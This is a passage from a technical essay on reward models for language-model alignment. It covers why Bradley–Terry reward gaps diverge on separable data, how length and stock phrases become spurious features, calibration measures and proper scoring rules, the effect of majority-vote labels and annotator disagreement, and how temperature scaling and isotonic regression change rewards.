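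So the discriminator was almost certain that good imitations were fake. The theory predicts the same certainty no matter how close the generated images come to real ones, as long as the two sets remain separable. In that case, the discriminator's confidence that an image is fake doesn't indicate how much worse the image is than a real one.

Adversarial imitation learning turns such a discriminator into a reward. The discriminator learns to tell an expert's behavior from the policy's, and the policy gets a higher reward for behavior that resembles the expert's. Reinforcement learning uses the reward's value and needn't pass a gradient through the discriminator, so the problem here is low reward variance. Suppose the policy's outputs all receive probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.001 of being the expert's. If the probability is the reward, the rewards differ by at most 0.0009. Razin and colleagues'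 results imply that such low variance can make learning very slow.

Taking logarithms widens the difference to 2.3 but doesn't make it reliable. Moving an output from one end of that range to the other changes the discriminator's loss by about 0.0009, so training has done little to order these outputs correctly. Arjovsky and Bottou found a related trade-off in GANs. Giving the generator a logarithmic objective avoided vanishing gradients, but the gradients became large and erratic as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse.

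One remedy is to add random noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. The noise makes the two classes overlap, so the discriminator's output again varies with the distance between generated and real images, and the generator's gradient moves its images toward nearby real ones. How fast confidence changes with distance then depends on how much noise the developer adds.

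### Do shared features and noisy labels prevent this?

A developer can fairly object that preference data are far from perfectly separable. Labelers often disagree, as InstructGPT's did, and many pairs share features, so contradictory labels on similar pairs should limit the gaps. Sun and Shen (2024) provide theoretical support for this objection in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They acknowledge that each response is compared with few others, but establish a convergence rate for Bradley–Terry reward models when neural networks learn from embeddings, the numerical features that a language model extracts from text.

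Noise alone doesn't always stop the gaps from diverging, however. Candès and Sur recount Thomas Cover's result that, when there are many features and examples, a linear rule can almost certainly separate labels assigned by coin flips if there are fewer than twice as many examples as features. The language model Mistral 7B represents a response with 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. A linear reward model on those features could therefore perfectly separate almost any set of fewer than about 8,000 random labels, and its gaps would diverge even though there was no preference to learn.

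Candès and Sur extend the result to labels that do depend on the features, assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. This dependence makes the classes easier to separate, so finite estimates require still more examples per feature. As the dependence becomes very strong, the highest ratio of features to examples that allows finite estimates falls to zero. Real features aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide.

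Most reward models also adjust the features themselves during training, which gives them far more freedom than a linear rule. A reward model scores a response by multiplying its final internal vector for that response by a set of weights, so lengthening the vector can widen the gap between two responses' scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Bradley–Terry training spreads out the lengths of these vectors excessively, and they identify this as the main reason that reward models overfit. They added a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch centered on zero and discourages extreme values. Accuracy on a difficult benchmark rose by more than 5%, so the extra-large scores evidently weren't needed to predict preferences.

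The reply holds best when comparisons greatly outnumber the features that training can adjust, similar pairs carry conflicting labels, and training stops before the model memorizes individual pairs. Gaps are then finite and may come close to the log density ratio, which still measures separability. But even a large, noisy dataset can fail to limit the weight on a single feature. Suppose a certain apology appears in 40 of 100,000 pairs, always in the rejected answer. A rule that only penalizes the apology ranks those 40 pairs correctly and scores the two answers in every other pair equally. This is quasi-complete separation, so the penalty for the apology has no finite best value, however noisy the remaining labels are.

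### Length and stock phrases

A feature gets a high logit when it is much more common on one side, whether or not it caused anyone's choice, so the apology may not be what judges disliked. If a stock phrase appears in 19% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, a classifier that uses only the phrase is 95% confident that any answer containing it is good. Readers might not care about the phrase. It might be one often used by a model that writes good answers for other reasons.

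The South African pair has several such features. The preferred answer names the right president, but it is also 33 words long, while the other is two, and it begins with "As of my last update". Suppose a linear reward model has one feature for length and another for factual correctness, and the two answers differ three times as much on length as on correctness. If every training pair is like this one, gradient descent from zero gives length three times the weight of correctness. Because the difference in length is also three times as large, length accounts for nine-tenths of the reward gap, or 2.65 of a total of 2.94, and correctness accounts for the other 0.29.

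The mistake can't be detected from the training labels, because the longer answer is always the correct one in the training pairs. But when a long answer naming Zuma is compared with a short one naming Ramaphosa, the gap is 2.65 − 0.29, or about 2.35, in favor of Zuma, so the classifier gives the wrong answer a 0.91 chance of winning.

Pairs in which the longer answer is wrong would help the classifier separate length from correctness, provided that judges choose the correct answer. If the judges favor length, more of their labels would only help the classifier estimate that bias more precisely. Hong and colleagues note that language models used as annotators often favor verbose answers. When they trained a policy against a reward model with their penalty on extreme scores, the policy's responses became 40% shorter while its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose by 7%. Much of the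 extra length that a policy can learn from an ordinary reward model therefore seems to add little that the benchmark's judge values.

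## Calibration and proper scoring rules

A classifier that has mistaken length for correctness can give a wrong answer a 0.91 chance of winning. To find out whether such numbers are accurate, a developer can set aside some labelled pairs before training and later count how often the predictions come true. If answers with a 0.91 chance win about 91% of their comparisons, the classifier is calibrated at that level. Full calibration requires

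$$P\big(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every value } p \text{ that the classifier outputs}$$

X stands for the features of a case, and f(X) is the probability the classifier gives an event, such as a win for the first of two outputs. Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The condition pools all cases to which the classifier gives the same probability, so pairs of cover letters and pairs of medical answers count together if they all get 0.70.

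### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few cases share the same probability, so developers usually sort them into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 held-out pairs.

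| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Share predicted correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, weighting each bin b by its share of the cases:

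$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

In the example it is 0.06. This classifier is overconfident, and more so at higher confidence.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the pairs have a confidence of 0.6, half have 0.8, and the classifier is right on 70% of each half. With one bin for all the pairs, the average confidence is 0.70 and the ECE is zero, because underconfidence on the first half cancels overconfidence on the second. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE is 0.10. Narrower bins avoid this cancellation but contain fewer pairs, so chance alone produces an error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.75 on 20 pairs, the share it gets right will differ from 0.75 by about 0.08 on average.

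A low ECE can also hide large errors in the biggest rewards, a weakness that matters more when the confidence becomes a reward. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs have a confidence of 0.999, and the classifier is right on 95 of them. These pairs add only 0.0005 to the ECE. But if a developer uses logits as the reward with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the favored output by 999, when 95% accuracy would justify a factor of only 19.

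### A calibrated classifier that can't rank

Suppose 70% of the outputs in a dataset are labeled "good", and a classifier gives every output a 0.70 chance of being good. The classifier is perfectly calibrated but useless as a source of rewards, because every output gets the same reward.

Similarly, suppose a classifier that compares two answers always gives the longer one a 0.70 chance of winning. The longer answer wins 95% of the time on the half of the prompts that ask for explanations, and 45% of the time on the half that ask for quick commands. It wins 70% of all comparisons, so the classifier is again perfectly calibrated. But the classifier's reward gap is 0.85 for every pair, and it favors the less popular answer on the prompts that ask for quick commands.

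A better classifier might recognize the type of prompt and give the longer answer 0.95 on one half of the prompts and 0.45 on the other. It would also be calibrated. Two perfectly calibrated classifiers can therefore give the same answer a 0.70 and a 0.95 chance of beating the same rival. The judges' preference is the same in both cases, so calibration doesn't make confidence a measure of how strong that preference is.

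### Why accurate probabilities minimize the loss

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how researchers in the 1970s developed such rules for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. In machine learning, the score is usually a loss, so lower is better.

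The cross-entropy loss that trains most reward models is strictly proper. Suppose an event has true probability q and the forecast is p. The expected loss and its slope are

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the only minimum is at p = q.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Its expected value is

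$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is also strictly proper.

Some plausible scoring rules are not strictly proper. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. For an event with probability 0.70, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. A classifier trained on this loss would learn to assign a probability of 1 to whichever output is more likely to be preferred. Counting correct picks is proper but not strictly proper. A benchmark that uses it doesn't test confidence, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same output score the same.

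The Brier score and cross-entropy loss are both strictly proper, so the true probability minimizes each in expectation, but they penalize errors near certainty differently. A forecast of 0.999 for an event with probability 0.95 and a forecast of 0.749 for one with probability 0.70 are both too high by 0.049, and each adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier score. The first adds about 24 times as much to the expected cross-entropy loss as the second. This makes cross-entropy a better check on rewards made from logits, because a given change in probability also changes the logit most near certainty.

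### Splitting the Brier score

A low Brier score requires more than calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the parts. Group the cases by forecast, and let w_k be the share of cases in group k, p_k their forecast and o_k the frequency of the event among them. By the formula above, the average score within a group is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over the groups and writing ō for the overall frequency gives

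$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is an error despite its name, and is zero for a calibrated classifier. Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, so it is larger when the classifier separates likely wins from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the data.

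The next table applies the split to predictions of the longer answer's chance of winning. The third classifier sorts the prompts as well as the second does, but its probabilities are too extreme.

| Chance given to the longer answer | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for explanations, 0.45 for commands | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1475 |
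| 0.99 for explanations, 0.20 for commands | 0.032 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.1795 |

The third classifier scores better than the first, even though the first is perfectly calibrated. Mapping 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.20 to 0.45 would correct the third's calibration, but no such mapping can improve the first, because its outputs are all the same.

Resolution rises when the classifier separates pairs by how often the longer answer wins, regardless of how much the judges care, so it doesn't measure preference strength either.

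### What the best possible classifier returns

A classifier must give the same probability to all pairs whose features look the same to it. Under a strictly proper rule, its average loss on those pairs is lowest when that probability equals the share of them in which the first output won. The best possible classifier is therefore

$$f^*(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

More data and better optimization can bring a classifier closer to f\*, and better features can change f\* itself by separating pairs that used to look alike. Either way, f\* is still the frequency of a label. Utility doesn't appear in the formula, so confidence measures intensity only if something else ties label frequencies to utility differences.

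The argument from choice frequency tries to link a classifier's confidence to the strength of a preference through four premises. A proper scoring rule supports only the last, that the classifier's probability for an option equals how often judges pick it, and only if the features distinguish pairs with different frequencies. The other three concern how judges choose and what the data record, so lowering the loss can't make them true.

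A calibration test also can't show that these premises are false. When most readers miss a serious error in a fluent answer, the noise isn't symmetric, yet a classifier that favors that answer can still pass the test.

### How the labeling procedure sets the target

The frequency that a classifier learns is that of the recorded label, which may not be one person's pick. Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If each of five independently chosen judges prefers A with probability p, the majority picks A with probability

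$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}p^i(1-p)^{5-i}$$

| Agreement rate for A | Chance that a majority of five picks A | Logit from individual labels | Logit from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 68% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 2.94 | 6.76 |

A classifier trained on majority labels should give A the probability in the second column. If it does, it is perfectly calibrated to its labels but overstates how many people prefer A. With logits as the reward and β = 1, the president pair's factor rises from 19 to about 860, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. The ratio between the president pair's gap and the letter pair's gap rises from 3.5 to 4.1, so a change of units wouldn't undo the effect.

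Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare training on individual labels with training on majority votes. In their simplest case, the features follow a normal distribution, and all labelers apply the same linear rule with logistic noise. Training on every individual label recovers the rule's weights, while training on majority votes recovers their direction but inflates their size by a factor that grows in proportion to the square root of the number of labelers. When there are already many labelers, quadrupling their number roughly doubles every reward gap in the model trained on majority votes.

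Majority labels have an advantage when the model's assumptions about labeler noise are wrong. In that case, adding labelers keeps slowly improving the direction learned from majority votes, but eventually stops improving the direction learned from individual labels. A developer who needs only a ranking may therefore have a reason to use majority labels. However, Cheng and colleagues found that majority labels led to worse calibration and more classification errors in experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one. They also note that voting can make a dataset separable, in which case finite best-fit weights may not exist.

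Filtering also shifts the target. Suppose judges prefer the tighter letter 70% of the time, and a developer keeps only pairs on which at least four of five judges agree. About 56% of such pairs survive, and the tighter letter wins in 94% of those. If the developer instead uses a single AI judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, every pair's true frequency is 0 or 1. Any confidence between these values then reflects the classifier's difficulty in predicting the AI judge, not how much people agree.

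A label can also stand for a correct answer. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) study how well the share of votes for an answer predicts that the answer is right. Across 39 datasets, the shares generally understated the probability of being right, because a majority can be more accurate than its individual judges. If 1,000 judges each independently find the right answer with probability 0.7, about 700 will vote for it, but the majority is almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd grows, vote shares become calibrated to the truth only if the judges' average accuracy approaches 100%.

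One dataset has ten human judgments for each of 800 sentence pairs on whether one sentence follows from the other. The human vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9%. Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, reduced the error to 6.8%, though it tended to be overconfident. When language models did the labeling, the vote shares had an error of 1.5% and Dawid–Skene had 8.9%. Perhaps the models often made the same mistakes, so a large majority was weaker evidence of the truth than it would have been if the votes were independent.

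If 70% of judges pick an answer, that share can accurately forecast the next judge's pick but be a poor forecast of which answer is correct. Before calling a classifier calibrated, a developer has to say whether it should predict judges' picks or the correct answer.

### Reward models on agreed, tied and split pairs

By 2022, some reward models for chat assistants were well calibrated on held-out comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness judgments picked the preferred response about as often as the sigmoid of their score gaps implied, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident. These results supported using the scores to predict win rates, at least for responses like those in the data. But the comparisons excluded pairs where the annotator chose the weakest level of preference.

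An overall match of this kind doesn't show whether a reward model is less confident when people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref annotators could also call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators per pair rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated differences in these ratings as preferences and restored pairs that the published dataset omits for high disagreement. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this standard, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

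To find out why pairs were split, the researchers developed a list of causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 split pairs from each dataset, and could assign a pair more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
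| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

These shares are rough, since they come from only 50 pairs per dataset. Still, most of the causes are differences in what people want, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes explain most disagreements better than annotator error does. Collecting more votes would measure such a split more accurately but wouldn't remove it.

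They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with the majority's choice as the label and once with every annotator's choice as a separate label. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. The next table gives each model's average confidence in the response it favored. Pairs count as agreed if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and as tied if most annotators called a tie.

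| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tied | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Majority labels raised confidence on both kinds of pair, as the binomial calculation predicts. The models were less confident about ties than about agreed preferences. But they were about as confident on split pairs as on agreed pairs, even when trained on every label. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's majority ratings did somewhat better. The average difference between its ratings for the two responses was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on split pairs and 0.86 on ties, but 1.34 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses.

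Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small reward gap helps identify these strongly split pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen strongly split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without a strong split, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, which means their gaps were, if anything, slightly larger when annotators strongly disagreed.

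The models could still have been calibrated, because a calibrated classifier can give agreed and split pairs the same confidence if it can't tell them apart. But this result means a developer can't infer from a large reward gap that nearly everyone prefers the same response. One plausible reason for large gaps on split pairs is that the two responses often differ in conspicuous ways. In a MultiPref pair about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one response has 356 words and the other has 53. If a reward model has learned that longer responses usually win, it will give such a pair a large gap, however divided readers are about length.

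Other models can detect some of the disagreement from the text. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, using all the annotators' labels and their grades of preference. These models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying strong splits. A model that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings over the five points scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance models predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the difference in how well they identify disagreement.

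An AI judge's verdicts may not reflect the disagreement either. On MultiPref, a language model that compared the two responses picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where people agreed, 73.8% of pairs where they split, and 42.6% of ties. A preference classifier trained on those verdicts would have little chance to learn which pairs divide people.

### Matching the shares of annotators

A stricter standard is to match the agreement rate on every pair instead of on average within a bin. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose meeting it with an ensemble of reward functions. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes serves as the prediction. If seven of ten equally weighted functions favor the tighter letter, the predicted share is 70%. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

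$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where p̂ is the ensemble's share for a pair and p\* is the share of the whole population of annotators. The classifier that always gives the longer answer 0.70 fails here. Its forecast is off by 0.25 on every prompt, so its average squared error is 0.0625.

A small ensemble can be close to calibrated. Drawing k annotators at random and using each one's preferences as a reward function gives an expected squared error of p\*(1 − p\*)/k on a pair. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough to keep it at or below 0.01. But nobody has access to annotators' complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even when every pair's true share is known. They instead use an approximation that trains one reward model on the observed shares, trains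 the next on the errors that remain, and adjusts the weights after each addition.

Measuring an ensemble's error is also difficult with few annotators. If the true share is 70% and four people vote, the observed share has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/4, or 0.0525. Even a perfect ensemble would appear to have that error. Halpern and colleagues show that this extra amount is the same for every ensemble, so a developer can still compare ensembles.

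Tests of the method covered four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the share of annotators who preferred each response better than any single reward function that puts all its weight on one response. Such a function is easy to beat, because its squared error is at least 0.09 when 70% of people agree. A Bradley–Terry model whose reward gap gives a probability of 0.70 would have no error on such a pair, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting shares requires an ensemble. The stronger reason to use an ensemble is that each function can be used to train its own policy, and the resulting policies can represent different groups of users.

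Each function's vote counts the same whether it scores a response higher by 0.1 or by 10. A perfectly calibrated ensemble therefore shows how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it.

### Calibration when one answer is correct

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends calibration from pairs to rankings and shows that a model can give the correct probability for every pair but the wrong probabilities for whole rankings. Suppose all six rankings of three responses are equally common, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the ranking 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The model still gives each response the correct 50% chance of beating any other. But it gives response 2 only a 1/6 chance of being the best, when the true chance is 1/3. A reward model that is calibrated on pairs may therefore still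 be miscalibrated when the system picks the best of several responses.

Thies and colleagues examined this second task with reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In the parts of the benchmark they used, each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They converted the models' scores into each response's probability of being the best and calculated the ECE with ten bins. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that quality may vary more gradually in the first two areas, while one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong.

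Part of the correlation may come from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose two reward models each have an average confidence of 0.80 in their top-rated response, but one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%. Their average confidence is too high by 0.05 and 0.20, so the more accurate model is better calibrated. But a model that gives all four responses a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero even though its probabilities don't favor the correct response.

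The benchmark also has a different target from the training data. Suppose that, for each pair in a set, 70% of judges pick the correct response. A reward model that has learned this agreement rate gives each correct response a confidence of 0.70 and ranks every pair correctly. Its calibration error is zero against the judges' choices but 0.30 against the correct answers. Raising its confidence to fit the benchmark would make it a worse forecast of what people choose, and neither the original nor the raised confidence would show which correct answers matter most.

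A reward can also be called "calibrated" without being compared with labels. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting as half. A response at the median gets 0.5 and one near the top gets almost 1, however far apart the original scores were. The president prompt and the cover-letter prompt then have nearly the same spread of rewards, so this kind of calibration removes the differences in scale that a developer might have hoped to use as a measure of preference strength.

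## Temperature scaling and isotonic regression applied to a reward

A developer can recalibrate an overconfident reward model without retraining it, by passing its outputs through a simple function fitted on held-out labels. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways of doing this. Both aim to make the model's probabilities more accurate, but that doesn't necessarily make them better rewards.

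### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature. For a reward model, the procedure is:

1. For each held-out pair, calculate the gap gᵢ between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss, the average of −ln σ(gᵢ/T).
3. Divide every later gap by this T before converting it to a probability.

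A temperature above 1 moves probabilities toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. The table shows temperature scaling applied to the overconfident classifier from the previous section, with every pair in a bin assigned the bin's average confidence. The best temperature is about 1.58.

| Confidence before | Share predicted correctly | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
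| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The expected calibration error falls from 0.06 to about 0.01.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, which makes T easy to find. The loss has a single minimum if the classifier gets at least one held-out case wrong. If the classifier gets every case right, the rescaled gaps grow without limit, as they do in training on separable data. A reward model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting all of 20 held-out pairs right, so a very small held-out set can make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above as one safeguard.

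Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, replaces a logit z with az + b, where a and b are parameters. Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Unlike a temperature, the offset b shifts every logit equally, which corrects a bias toward one class, such as the bias that arises when good outputs are more common in use than in training. A classifier that compares two outputs doesn't need the offset. Swapping the outputs changes the gap from g to −g and should change the probability from p to 1 − p, which happens only if b is zero.

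The statistician David Cox used the one-parameter formula in 1958 to test whether probabilities were too extreme. In 2005, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana) reported that neural networks were well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the larger networks of its time were not, with calibration errors typically between 4% and 10%, and it made Cox's formula a standard correction for neural networks. Fitting a single temperature usually removed most of the error. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, it reduced the error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

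Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers such as ConvNeXt were instead underconfident on images like those they were trained on. Temperature scaling still worked, reducing ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Language models used as classifiers, however, can be severely overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, reports best temperatures from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B answering two-choice questions about latitude. A developer therefore has to measure the error for each model.

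The best temperature also depends on the labels used to fit it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested language models on whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that 100 people had judged. The temperature that best matched the spread of human votes was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted on single labels. For image classifiers, the ratio was about 1.3. The models were right only about half the time on one of the two language datasets, so the largest ratios may not apply to better classifiers. Isotonic regression left a similar mismatch, which suggests that the problem came from the labels rather than the simplicity of temperature scaling.

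### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions, it finds the one with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, dates from 1955:

1. Sort the held-out cases by score and treat each label, 0 or 1, as its own block.
2. If a block has a higher average than the block after it, merge the two and give the merged block the average of all its labels.
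3. Repeat until the averages never fall from one block to the next.

Suppose five cases, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the second and third are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into a block with an average of 0.5. This average lies between the 0 before it and the 1 after it, so no more merging is needed. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

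Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it is also more prone to overfitting. Each step depends only on the labels in its own block. If the true frequency in a block of 20 cases is 0.85, the fitted value has a standard error of 0.08. Temperature scaling uses all the labels to estimate one number, T. With the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example, the 95% interval for T runs from about 1.4 to 1.9.

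The top step is especially unreliable. If the highest-scoring held-out case has the label 1, isotonic regression assigns it a probability of exactly 1, however large the held-out set is. This happens because the method merges neighboring blocks only when the earlier one has a higher average, and no average can exceed 1. If a developer uses the logit as the reward, outputs on this step get an infinite reward unless the developer caps or smooths the probabilities.

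Which method calibrates better depends on the data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images for *CalArena* and found that smooth functions outperformed step functions. On two-class tasks, Platt scaling of the logits and two closely related methods did best on average. Isotonic regression can still do better when the distortion has an unusual shape. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared methods on data on telephone customers who might cancel their contracts, using models that gave extra weight to the rarer class. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five models, while temperature scaling failed to correct predictions that had clustered in two groups. Hekler and colleagues also got better results from isotonic regression than from temperature scaling on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

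### What a temperature does to the policy

If the reward is the score itself, dividing it by T changes the training objective to

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

The 1/T outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so dividing the reward by T is equivalent to multiplying the KL weight β by T. With T = 2 and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by 4.4 instead of 19, and the odds of the tighter letter by 1.5 instead of 2.3. Halving β restores the original factors. The temperature changes how far training moves the policy but not the relative sizes of the reward gaps, so the gap for the president pair is still 3.5 times the gap for the letter pair. A developer who chooses β by trial and error should therefore end up with the same policy with or without temperature scaling.

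*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also points out that when a reward is learned from choices, multiplying it by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature in the model of how people choose.

Dividing the reward by T has no effect in some methods. Best-of-N sampling picks the same output, because the order of the scores doesn't change. GRPO's values also stay the same, because the standard deviation it divides by changes by the same factor as the rewards. The scale does matter in soft best-of-N, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes. This method picks an output at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. If the only two candidates are the president answers, it picks the Ramaphosa answer 95% of the time at T = 1 and 81% of the time at T = 2.

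A temperature has a different effect when the reward is a probability. Suppose three outputs have logits of 0.85, 2.94 and 6.91 for beating a reference response.

| Temperature | Reward of first output | Reward of second output | Reward of third output | Gain from first to second | Gain from second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.813 | 0.969 | 0.209 | 0.156 |
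| 4 | 0.553 | 0.676 | 0.849 | 0.123 | 0.173 |

At T = 1, the first improvement adds five times as much reward as the second, but at T = 4 it adds less. Changing β can't undo this, because the temperature has changed the ratio between the gains. At very high temperatures, equal differences in logit give almost equal differences in reward. At very low temperatures, every output more likely than not to beat the reference gets a reward near 1, and every output likely to lose gets one near 0. Calibration selects a temperature by matching win rates, without regard to how strong the preferences are.

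### Plateaus in an isotonic reward

An isotonic reward is constant within each step. In the five-label example, the second and third cases both have a reward of 0.5, even though the classifier scores the third higher, and the fourth has twice that reward. Training therefore rewards the policy for improving an output only if the improvement moves the output's score to a higher step.

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between any two outputs on the same plateau, because they have equal rewards. In GRPO, a prompt provides no reward signal for the update if all its sampled outputs land on one plateau. Best-of-N sampling has to choose among tied outputs by some other rule, although the ranking the classifier learned could have separated them.

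Berta and colleagues tested a variant called centered isotonic regression, which connects the steps with sloping lines and generally gives better probabilities. A reward built with it has far fewer flat stretches. But its slopes still depend on which labels the algorithm merged, so a steep section doesn't necessarily mark an important improvement.

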